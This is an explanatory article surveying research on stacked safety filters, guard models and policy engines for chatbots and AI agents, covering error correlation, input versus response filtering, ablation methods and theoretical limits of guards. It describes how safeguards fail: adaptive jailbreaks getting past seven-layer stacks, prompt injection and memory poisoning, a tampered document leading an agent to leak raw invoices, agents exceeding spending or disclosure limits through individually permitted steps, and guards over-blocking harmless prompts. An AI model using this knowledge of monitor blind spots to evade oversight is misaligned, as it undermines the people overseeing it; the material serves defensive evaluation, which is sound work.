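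The veto rule extends to filters with more than two possible verdicts. In the system that Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, built at Oracle, a check on an AI agent can lead to one of four decisions:

allow < reflection < confirmation < block

"Reflection" sends feedback to the agent so that it can correct itself, and "confirmation" asks the user to approve the action. The checks run in parallel and the strictest decision applies. If two checks allow an email and a third asks for confirmation, the user has to confirm, whichever check finishes first. Kachuee and colleagues point out that this rule also avoids using another model to settle disagreements.

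*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies the same principle to three sources of authority: the permissions given to the agent, its owner's rules and the rules of the website it uses. If any one of them denies an action, the others can't override the denial. For example, a manager's approval under the owner's rules can't authorize a refund that the agent's permissions don't cover.

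Some results have no natural ranking. Limiting an agent's budget is neither stricter nor looser than taking away its email access. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) deals with this by comparing each part of a policy separately. An invented example:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools allowed | search, email | search, calendar | search |
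| Budget | $50 | $20 | $20 |
| Human approval | required | not required | required |
| Records to keep | messages | payments | messages and payments |

The paper states that policies can be combined in any order or grouping with the same result, and that applying a policy twice has the same effect as applying it once. Combining policies can't add a tool, raise a budget or remove an approval, but it can leave an agent unable to do anything, for example if two policies have no tool in common.

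Giving every check a veto also makes each one's false alarms final. Zaratiana and colleagues measured this when they let two extra predictions, of harm categories and attack strategies, change a prompt's verdict from safe to unsafe. The F1 score rose from 93.4 to 98.7 on a set of clear safety tests, but fell from 73.0 to 66.9 on a moderation benchmark with more borderline prompts. They kept only the override based on harm categories.

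### What policy engines prove

A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to an agent's actions. Because the rules are explicit, developers can prove how they combine.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such engine, built by Google DeepMind researchers. The engine denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it allows the action if any matching rule allows it, and applies a default if no rule matches. The researchers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that changing the order of the rules never changes the decision, and that adding rules can't undo a denial by an existing one. These theorems hold for every policy in the engine's language, so developers don't have to test each new policy for these properties.

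The order of the agent's actions can and should still affect the engine's decisions. For example, the engine may allow an agent to upload a report but deny the same upload after the agent has copied secret data into the file.

Adding a rule can also unblock an action that the engine denied only by default. Suppose a policy denies every action that no rule covers, and no rule covers calendar access. A new rule that allows calendar access will then unblock it, as the rule's author intended. The guarantee that adding a rule never unblocks an action therefore holds for prohibitions and other restrictions, but not for permissions.

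Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, make this distinction explicit. Their engine allows a call to a tool only if all of these conditions hold:

- at least one permit covers the call
- the call meets every requirement that applies
- no prohibition applies
- no check failed with an error

Adding a permit can satisfy the first condition but can't make up for a failure of another. The last condition prevents a less obvious failure. Suppose a rule allows payments to any account that is "not on the fraud list". If the list fails to load, a badly written program might find no match and approve every payment. The engine denies the call instead. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions match a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. Order doesn't affect the decision because the conditions are built from "and" and "or", which give the same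 result in any order.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* relies on a written proof and tests the code separately. The proof covers a mathematical model of the engine, so, as with BEK, it can't rule out mistakes in the code on its own. It also depends on five conditions, one of which is that the agent can't reach its tools by another route. Property tests check that the released code is order-independent and that extra restrictions never loosen a policy. The team also deliberately introduced faults into the combining logic to see whether the tests would detect them.

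### Why text rewrites need a fixed sequence

The same engine also changes the data that passes through it. For most of these changes, it can find the strictest combination. If one rule limits a search to 100 records and another to 20, the limit is 20. If one rule lets the agent see names and emails and another lets it see names and phone numbers, the agent sees only names.

This doesn't work for text in general. Suppose one rule masks all but the first four digits of a card number, and another masks all but the last four. Neither result is stricter, because each reveals something the other hides. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* acknowledges that free-text rewrites generally can't be ranked by strictness. Its engine always applies overlapping masks in a standard order. The proof also assumes that the replacement text from one mask can't trigger a later one.

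The fixed sequence makes the result independent of the order in which the rules match, much as sorting a guard model's rules does, but the chosen sequence may still be a poor one. The paper's monotonicity result doesn't cover partial masks, and the paper describes pattern-based masking as best effort because a pattern can miss sensitive text.

Redactors that only hide text can also avoid the problem by each reading the original text. Each redactor returns the positions of the characters to hide, and a program then hides every character that any redactor marked. The order therefore can't matter, and adding a redactor never reveals anything. With the two card rules, this hides all the digits, including the last four, which a support team may need. The method doesn't help with a rewriter that rephrases whole sentences, because its changes aren't a set of positions to hide, so a stack that contains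 one still needs a fixed order.

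## What a second filter adds and costs

Under a veto rule, adding a filter never unblocks a text. A new filter can catch harmful texts the others miss, but it can also block harmless texts they pass. The size of both effects depends on how much its errors overlap with theirs.

### Multiplying error rates

False positives add up across filters as they do across the segments of a long text. If five filters each flag 2% of harmless texts and their errors are independent, the stack blocks 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of harmless texts, even though each filter may look acceptable when tested alone.

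A harmful text gets through only if every filter misses it, so three filters that each miss 10% would together miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. Both results change if the filters all make the same mistakes:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Five filters that each flag 2% of harmless texts | 9.6% blocked | 2% blocked |
| Three filters that each miss 10% of harmful texts | 0.1% missed | 10% missed |

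When filters flag the same texts, the overlap keeps down the number of false alarms on harmless texts but makes the extra filters redundant on harmful ones.

Most real stacks fall somewhere between the two columns. For two filters with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful texts that both miss is, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it,

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

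where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With two miss rates of 10%, the filters together miss 1% if ρ = 0, 5.5% if ρ = 0.5 and 10% if ρ = 1. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, to 1.9%.

Filters with different designs can still miss the same threats, because some texts are harder to classify than others. Suppose 90% of threats are blunt and 10% are veiled, and each of three filters misses 2% of the blunt ones and 82% of the veiled ones. Each filter misses 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, about 5.5% of threats get past all three, which is 55 times the 0.1% that a developer would get by multiplying the overall rates.

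### Measuring the overlap

To measure ρ, a team has to run both filters on the same harmful texts and count how many both miss. If each filter misses 100 of 1,000 texts, we would expect about 10 joint misses if the misses were independent, while 55 would mean ρ = 0.5. Miss rates from two separate datasets aren't enough to calculate ρ. Counting the harmless texts that both filters flag gives the overlap in false alarms.

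This measurement needs labels, but a team deciding only whether to add a filter needs fewer. It can run the old and new filters on stored traffic and read the texts that only the new one flags, since under a veto rule only those verdicts would change. If there are 300 such texts and 20 are harmful, the new filter catches 20 more harmful texts and blocks 280 more harmless ones.

The team could also catch more harmful texts by lowering the old filter's threshold, so a fair comparison gives both options the same false positive rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, made this comparison for seven monitors: four guard models and three classifiers that read the protected model's internal activations. The test used 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. For 344 of them, the protected model, Gemma-4-31B, refused the blunt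 wording but answered a softer one.

The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, missed 153 of these 344 requests at a false positive rate of 1%. The best pair, with each monitor at its own 1% threshold, missed 108, but its combined false positive rate was 1.8%. At that same rate, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b alone missed 116, so the pair caught eight more requests.

No pair under a veto rule did better than the best single monitor when the pair had to stay within 1% in total. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests, compared with 153 for one alone. Each monitor needs a stricter threshold to keep the total at 1%, and the group evidently lost more from those thresholds than it gained from combining different monitors. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent.

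Wording probably explains much of this overlap. Llama Guard 3, for example, flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, and the other six monitors also flagged fewer requests as the wording became less direct. Indirect requests, like the veiled threats in the example, are hard for all the filters to catch.

### Filtering the question, the answer or both

Developers often add a second filter by running the same classifier on both the user's message and the chatbot's answer. In a July 2026 study, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire measured how this affects the answers users receive.

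Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts on sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from safe to severe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 answered each prompt once without a filter. Microsoft's commercial moderation service then screened the prompts, the answers or both, and people labelled the results. Harmful exposure is the share of all conversations in which the user sees a harmful answer. Usefulness is the share in which the user sees a harmless, relevant answer, which can be a refusal that addresses the request.

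The team repeated the comparison on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public dataset, with answers from GPT-5, a different filter and language models as graders:

| | Usefulness, Microsoft set | Harmful exposure, Microsoft set | Usefulness, ToxicChat | Harmful exposure, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.00% | 3.68% | 95.79% | 1.33% |
| Input only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 84.31% | 0.28% |
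| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 92.55% | 0.62% |
| Input and response | 45.84% | 0.96% | 83.20% | 0.19% |
| Response, with rewriting | 95.04% | 2.40% | 95.99% | 0.62% |

On the Microsoft set, adding an input filter to the response filter cut the number of harmful answers shown from 30 to 12. It also removed 498 useful answers, about 28 for each harmful one prevented. It added no useful answers, because under a veto rule a second filter can only remove answers. On ToxicChat, the input filter removed 529 useful answers and prevented 24 harmful ones, a ratio of 22 to 1.

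How many useful answers a second filter loses depends on which filter is already in place. On the Microsoft set, adding the response filter to the input filter blocked only 25 more useful answers and four more harmful ones, or about six useful answers for each harmful one. The input filter causes most of the loss, whether a developer adds it first or last.

The input filter removes so many harmless replies because the chatbots already handled most harmful prompts safely. Annotators labelled 618 prompts harmful, but only 37 led to a harmful answer. In the other 581 conversations, blocking the prompt replaced a harmless reply with a standard message.

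The fall in usefulness to 45.84% overstates how much people with ordinary questions lose. On the 632 harmless prompts, adding the input filter raised the published share of blocked conversations from 4.1% to 10.3%, which implies 39 more blocked conversations. At least 459 of the 498 lost answers (92%) were therefore replies to prompts labelled harmful, and many were probably refusals. Getting a standard message instead of a tailored refusal is a small loss for someone asking how to hurt a neighbour, but losing a supportive reply could be serious for someone who mentions suicide.

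A replay of 150,454 inputs from two days of real traffic suggests a similar tradeoff at a much smaller scale. Filtering both the input and the response, instead of only the response, added about 52 blocks and prevented about two harmful answers. Privacy rules kept people from reading this traffic, so the harm labels came from an unvalidated automatic grader.

### Rewriting the flagged answers

On the Microsoft set, users saw rewrites of 117 of the 120 answers that the response filter had blocked. Human reviewers judged all 117 safe and relevant, so the number of useful conversations rose by 117.

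The gain was large partly because most of the answers the filter flagged were harmless. It flagged only 16 of the 46 harmful answers, along with 104 that were harmless by the study's definition. The other 30 harmful answers never reached the rewriter, so even a better rewriter couldn't have kept them from users.

Most of the replacements were refusals. The system sent 83 of the 120 flagged answers to a branch that writes a refusal with a safer suggestion, and the other 37 to a branch that tries to keep the content. At least 80 of the 117 recovered conversations therefore ended in a refusal. In one case, the system replaced a detailed and harmless rebuttal of a stereotype about Hindus with a short refusal, and both versions counted as useful.

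Hu and colleagues stress that equal counts of harmful answers don't prove rewriting is as safe as blocking. None of the 117 rewrites contained harmful text, but the true rate of harmful rewrites could still be as high as about 2.6%.

The researchers also warn that the prompts were deliberately rich in harmful content, so the percentages don't describe normal traffic. The study covers only single exchanges in English. It uses the same classifier at both points, although classifiers built for each might do better. It didn't measure the total delay for users, even though a response filter has to hold back a streamed answer or retract it later.

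They therefore suggest choosing a limit on harmful exposure first, then the most useful arrangement that meets it. On the Microsoft set without rewriting, filtering only the response is the most useful arrangement if the limit is 2.40% or more. Filtering only the input is the most useful for limits between 1.28% and 2.40%, and only filtering both meets a limit between 0.96% and 1.28%. None of the arrangements meets a limit below 0.96%.

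### Seven safeguards around one model

The arithmetic is less reliable against attackers, because they adapt to whatever filters they face. In their August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak resistance to misuse. The safeguards were a guard model, two classifiers that read the model's activations, two simple text filters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a component that compares the model's answers across several altered copies of a prompt. In three independent runs, an automated attack tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests.

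Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three measurements that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each one separately
- whether two safeguards fail on the same text
- how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds

The formula for joint misses applies only to failures on the same text. To learn what a deployed product would face, testers have to attack the whole stack.

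When the attack adapted to each safeguard separately, its successes against any two safeguards other than the guard model correlated at 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the attack against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62, so the overlap may only reflect that some requests succeed more easily than others. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without any safeguard removed 71% of the association. Without the comparison to the unprotected model, which serves the same purpose as a repeat-run baseline for flips, the study would have seemed to show that the safeguards share weaknesses.

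Two of the safeguards tested on the same 800 texts had a correlation of exactly 1, which is also misleading. Neither blocked anything, so both returned the model's own answer every time. A tester can recognize this by including the unprotected model in the comparison.

The whole stack did worse than the separate tests predicted:

| | Predicted from separate tests | Measured on the whole stack |
|---|---|---|
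| Attacks that succeeded, six safeguards without the guard model | 47% | 57% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |
| Harmless prompts refused, all seven, on a second test set | 90% | 99.5% |

The prediction for attacks counts a request as successful only if it succeeded against all six safeguards separately. The strongest safeguard alone let through 65%, and stacking all six lowered that by 7 points instead of the predicted 17. None of the four pairs the team attacked did better than its stronger member alone.

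The guard model was much stronger, with only 3.0% of attacks succeeding against it. Adding the other six safeguards brought this to 2.3%, a difference too small to separate from chance. It also raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 26% to 83%. (The unprotected model refused 8%.)

The stack refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that no safeguard refused alone. A true veto stack can't do this. But two of these safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A developer therefore can't compute the false positive rate of such a stack from its parts, even knowing exactly how their errors overlap.

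These rates are for one model and one kind of attack. Against another kind, tested with about a thirtieth as many attempts, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%. On Llama 2, an older model that refuses more readily, the six-safeguard stack let through 6.3%, again more than predicted (1.3%). Both models are small and date from 2023, so these gaps may differ in size in current products.

### Refusals the model would have made anyway

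A chatbot's training already makes it refuse many harmful requests, and an evaluator can easily misattribute those refusals to a filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the model's refusals from the filter's blocks. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a fixed message and the request never reaches the model. An evaluator can count the blocks by searching stored answers for that exact message, then use a judge to count the model's refusals among the rest, without rerunning the system.

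One guard model, placed in front of two chatbots, produced 41–45% of all refusals when it read what the attacker had sent. It produced none when the harmful request was in a part of the input that it doesn't read, and 99% when the evaluators gave it a plain version of a disguised request, which no deployed guard would receive. In a related test, one system refused all 100 requests, 99 of them through its guard, while a system with a different guard refused 91 without that guard producing any of the refusals.

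Zhang and colleagues point out that a share of refusals does not measure harm prevented. The chatbot might have refused many of the requests that the guard blocked first. To find out what the guard adds, an evaluator has to run the chatbot without it and count the requests that the chatbot answers harmfully and the guard would have blocked.

Karne did something close to this by measuring each monitor separately on requests that the protected model answered and on those it refused. In the indirect wording, Gemma answered 340 of the 647 requests:

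| Guard model | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

Every guard detected a larger share of the requests that the model would have refused anyway than of those it would have answered. An overall detection rate doesn't show this difference because it counts both kinds of request equally.

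Retraining one guard helped more than adding another. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, and its detection rate on new indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%. False alarms on harmless questions with violent words, such as how to kill a computer process, also rose from 0.4% to 9.4%, though a modified training method brought them down to 4.8%.

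### Removing a stage or fixing its verdict

Developers usually measure what one stage of a cascade contributes by switching it off and counting the detections they lose. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show that this method can give very different results for the same stage. They studied BARBICAN, their research group's filter for detecting prompt injection in AI agents' tool calls. One stage is a classifier that judges only borderline inputs, and the system blocks most of those the classifier doesn't clear.

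The team tried several ways of taking the classifier out of action on 25,000 test prompts, half of them malicious:

| Change to the classifier | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Removed, with its inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Removed, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Removed, with the system's own fallback rule | 12 |
| Kept, but always answers "malicious" | 12 |
| Kept, but always answers "harmless" | 140 |

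Removing a stage also changes what happens to the inputs it would have judged. When BARBICAN treated those inputs as allowed, it no longer applied the rule that blocks unresolved cases, and losing that rule caused most of the 674 changes. Holding the classifier's verdict constant leaves the rest of the system in place and isolates the effect of the classifier's answers.

The two fixed verdicts lead to different outcomes on only 152 inputs, so no classifier in that position could affect more than 152 decisions. All 152 inputs were malicious, so a perfect classifier would have done no better than one that always answers "malicious". The real classifier did slightly worse, since all 12 changes in that row were improvements.

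The classifier had so little influence because of its position. Earlier stages sent it 7,453 inputs, of which 96.8% were malicious, and strict rules prevented it from releasing any of the harmless ones. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions. The stronger classifier changed 1,015 decisions when the team put it in an earlier stage that helps decide which inputs count as borderline.

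Removing a stage isn't always a misleading way to test whether it is useful. The team also simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which 48% of the borderline inputs were malicious and the later stage could release many harmless ones. Removing that stage changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on how its inputs were then handled. Giving it a fixed verdict changed 1,288 or 721, depending on which verdict was used. The stage was clearly useful here, because it made 519 more correct decisions than the better of the two fixed verdicts.

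Published evaluations rarely contain enough information to tell these situations apart. Of 19 layered defences that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş examined, 16 measured their stages by removing or isolating them, and none tried a fixed verdict. They recommend that developers report three things for a stage that sees only part of the traffic:

- the share of its inputs that are malicious, and how many harmless ones it can release
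- what happens to its inputs when it is off
- the results with its verdict fixed each way

### A memory defence that lost its data

The calculations above also assume that every filter in the stack is working. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) describes a stack in which one filter wasn't working. Some AI agents store facts from conversations and look them up later, and an attacker may try to plant false ones. Bhowmik tested four defences. Three screened messages before the agent stored anything from them, using a list of suspicious phrases, a check on who wrote the message, and a language model. The fourth, a reranker, used a language model to judge each stored memory when the agent retrieved it.

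The program combined the defences by wrapping each one around the next. The reranker was written to access the stored memories directly, but another wrapper was in between, so it failed with an error on every question. Bhowmik fixed this before the reported runs.

The error message made the fault easy to notice. If the reranker had approved everything it couldn't check, the stack would have kept running with one defence missing. An earlier version of the code did treat a failed call to the language model as approval. The corrected version stops when a call fails and checks that each defence has given exactly one verdict on every item it should have judged. Other developers could copy this check, since it needs no labels.

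The repaired stack added little overhead on harmless conversations. Compared with the unprotected agent, the language-model screen used 1.5% more tokens, the reranker 3.0%, and the full stack 4.5%. The other two defences made no model calls and never blocked anything. No defence detectably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, but the test had only 255 questions, so a loss of a few points could have gone undetected. The test included no attacks, so it did not measure the benefit of the defences.

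Some of the reranker's mistakes also did not show up in the accuracy figures. Used alone, the reranker withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, reviewers found a good reason to withhold only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases.

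## What passing these tests does not show

A filter that blocks every message and one that allows every message both satisfy monotonicity, order-independence and invariance, because their verdicts stay the same whatever a tester adds, rewords or reorders. Useless rewriters can also pass. One that returns every text unchanged is idempotent and commutes with every other rewriter, and one that deletes everything is idempotent too.

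Training a real guard only for consistency can push it in this direction, as the averaging method in *Guarding the Meaning* did.

### Consistent and wrong

The properties limit how a filter's verdicts may differ from one another, but they don't require any verdict to be right. In this invented test, a team runs four filters on 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages, each in two wordings:

| | Filter A | Filter B | Blocks everything | Passes everything |
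|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a flip | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful messages passed in both wordings | 4 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmless messages flagged in both wordings | 18 | 18 | 900 | 0 |

Filters A and B have the same flip rate, but B passes 15 times as many harmful messages in both wordings. Without labels, the team sees only the first row, where the two useless filters look best.

A flip rate does put limits on the error rate, though they are wide. If two wordings mean the same, a flip means that exactly one of the two verdicts is wrong. A pair without a flip contains either no wrong verdicts or two. For a flip rate r, the share e of all verdicts that are wrong must therefore satisfy

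r/2 ≤ e ≤ 1 − r/2

With a flip rate of 2%, the error rate could be anything from 1% to 99%.

Real guards with similar consistency can differ widely in accuracy. Before consistency training, the smaller Granite Guardian and the larger ShieldGemma had nearly equal flip rates on paraphrases, but their accuracy differed by 32 percentage points. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) similarly found that, among models that make predictions from tables of data, the more accurate ones were not systematically more consistent.

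Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how often wrong answers were consistent. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers, each in its original form and in three variants, such as paraphrases, and scored the agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had an agreement score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Requiring perfect agreement reduced the share of all answers that were both wrong and consistent only from 5.24% to 5.05%.

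Comparing the two models didn't solve the problem either. Both models answered 4,264 of the same items, and both were wrong on 282 of them, compared with about 45 if their errors had been independent. These questions had several possible answers. A filter has only two verdicts, so when it is wrong on two versions of a message, it gives the same verdict both times. Consistent errors may well be at least as common among filters.

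A team therefore also needs labelled data, and it has to count both the unsafe requests that are allowed and the legitimate ones that are blocked. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues compared four screens on which people approve or reject an AI agent's next action. They reported approval rates for both legitimate and unsafe requests, because a screen that made people reject everything would otherwise look perfect. People approved 24% of unsafe requests when the screen stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, and 55% when it showed a plain prompt. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests with the first screen, 86% compared with 92%.

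Software testers can estimate what a set of tests misses by inserting faults on purpose. In *PROGRESS* (2026), automatically generated properties caught 328 of 562 inserted faults (58%) in ordinary programs, but only 20% of the faults that slightly shifted the boundary of a condition. A filter with a badly chosen threshold has this kind of fault. A monotone classifier stays monotone when its threshold is raised from 0.5 to 0.9, so it would still pass a monotonicity test even if it now missed many more threats.

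Tests with known answers can catch many more faults than property tests. In one module examined in *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), hand-written examples caught 76% of the inserted faults and property tests caught 26%. Across four modules with 366 faults, property tests caught only three that the examples had missed, although property tests caught far more faults per test.

### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

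For some policies, no amount of labelled data or engineering can remove every error. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026), Amer, Kinczel and Long proved which policies these are. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that always finishes and either blocks or passes each output. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Blocking everything meets the first requirement, and passing everything meets the second.

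Their theorem concerns a language model that can produce any finite text. An exact guard for such a model exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every output, whether the policy forbids it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs, and a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

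Checking a text against a list of banned phrases is decidable. A program can read the text once from start to finish and check for each phrase, much as a web sanitizer reads its input.

A policy against programs that would delete a user's files is undecidable. For any program P, one can write a second program that simulates P without letting it touch any files, then deletes the user's files. The second program deletes the files if and only if P finishes. A guard that always judged such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. A policy that forbids only deletions within the first 1,000 steps is decidable, because the guard can run the program for 1,000 steps and see whether it deletes any files.

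A guard must make infinitely many errors. If it were wrong on only finitely many outputs, say 500, a programmer could make it exact by listing those outputs as exceptions, but the theorem rules out an exact guard.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it means for a real product. A chatbot with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so in principle a complete list of the forbidden ones would be an exact guard. But if the policy is undecidable, no single algorithm can produce the right guard for every maximum length. The theorem also applies only to precisely defined policies, and few rules about harassment or self-harm are that precise. For messages that cause harm through their reader, Amer and colleagues prove undecidability only for an imaginary reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this is not a theorem about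 persuasion.

The theorem also doesn't set a minimum average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite list of outputs covers 99.9% of what the model will produce. A guard that passes the permitted outputs on that list and blocks everything else never misses a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the traffic. Its infinitely many errors all fall on outputs that rarely or never occur. An attacker may look for those outputs, so a low average error with ordinary users doesn't guarantee a low one under attack. Amer and colleagues also show that no general method can build such a guard from every list.

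A guard can satisfy the algebraic properties exactly even when no guard can enforce the policy exactly. For example, a guard that blocks everything satisfies monotonicity and invariance.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

An exact guard may exist but be too slow to use. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, proves that for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

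The proof relies on the cryptographic assumptions that time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist. Time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A second result covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. It applies where the harm of an answer is very hard to judge, as it might be for a complex business plan that subtly disadvantages some customers. A third result extends the limits to filters that edit a prompt instead of rejecting it.

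These worst-case results show that some models would defeat every such filter, but they don't give an error rate for current products. The condition about speed is realistic because guard models are usually much smaller than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that auditors should have access to the model's internals.

Property tests wouldn't reveal that a filter can't distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Such a filter passes both tests, and its verdicts look consistent.

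### Permitted steps with a forbidden total

Even a filter that judges each action correctly can miss a violation spread over several actions. In an example from *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), by Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three $90 purchases in one day. Each is within the purchase limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

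Checking single purchases more accurately can't help, because the third request may be identical to the first. A deterministic filter that sees only the request must give both the same verdict, so the consistency a tester would normally want guarantees the violation.

The timing of a check can cause a similar failure. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that must refer any account with over $250,000 in past losses to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000 and lets the account through. A later document adds $75,000, but the workflow doesn't repeat the check. Running the check last works for one quantity, but a workflow may have limits on several quantities that become final at different steps.

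Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested the problem on live agents. The agents handled a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure. Every single action was permitted, but the total could exceed the limit. Each agent did 60 runs with each guard:

| Guard | Runs over the limit, Qwen3-30B | Runs over the limit, Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
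| None | 22 | 0 |
| Compares each action with the task | 20 | 0 |
| Tracks the total disclosed | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance. The guard that tracked the total stopped every violation and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs, as expected of a guard that enforces the same limit the test measures. The study covers only one task. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, so how often the gap in a per-action guard matters depends on the agent.

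Some filters need to track more than a running sum. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A tampered document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and a few steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The researchers' monitor records which files came from which, and it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 16 without its running record of the agent's past actions.

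When the monitor could block actions, one agent carried out a forbidden action in 6 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. These results depend on complete logs. When some log data was missing, the monitor caught only 51 of the 80 violations, and blocking every uncertain case reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 77%.

A guard that tracks total daily spending will fail a simple test of whether identical requests get the same verdict, because it allows the first $90 purchase and blocks the third. The tester has to treat the purchase history as part of the input. Identical requests with identical histories should then get the same verdict, and adding a purchase to the day's history should never unblock a later one.

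### What a violation still proves

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used failed tests to find errors that no human expert could have labelled. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can say exactly how good a difficult position is, but in a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating the board can't change who is winning. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations before and after rotation differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, so at least one of them must have been wrong.

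The same method works for monotonicity. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they added crimes to the suspect's record. They used strict rules so that every violation would be a real error, accepting that they would find fewer. As with filters, this depends on choosing changes that shouldn't alter the answer, such as added text that gives no relevant context.

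Finding violations can take little effort, because a program generates the inputs and compares the outputs. In the chess tests, a search that kept modifying the most inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

Comparing outputs can also reveal faults that no check on a single run can prove. Pandey and colleagues describe an assistant that may tell others when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot holds a confidential interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable by itself, because an assistant that ignored the reason could have made it. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore pass both, and only comparing them reveals that the reason affected the offer.

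Nine language models judged these runs one action at a time. Eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the other, Kimi-K2.6, blocked something in three. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17. But the comparison has to focus on what the policy protects. In a similar audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6, an early analysis reported a leak because the wording differed between conditions, but the assistant had offered identical slots in both.

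Inconsistency also helps a team decide which answers to label. In the finance tests, 10% of the answers had an agreement score below 0.8, but they contained 40% of the errors. About a third of these answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. A team that checks one answer in ten would therefore find about four times as many errors by choosing the inconsistent answers as by choosing at random.
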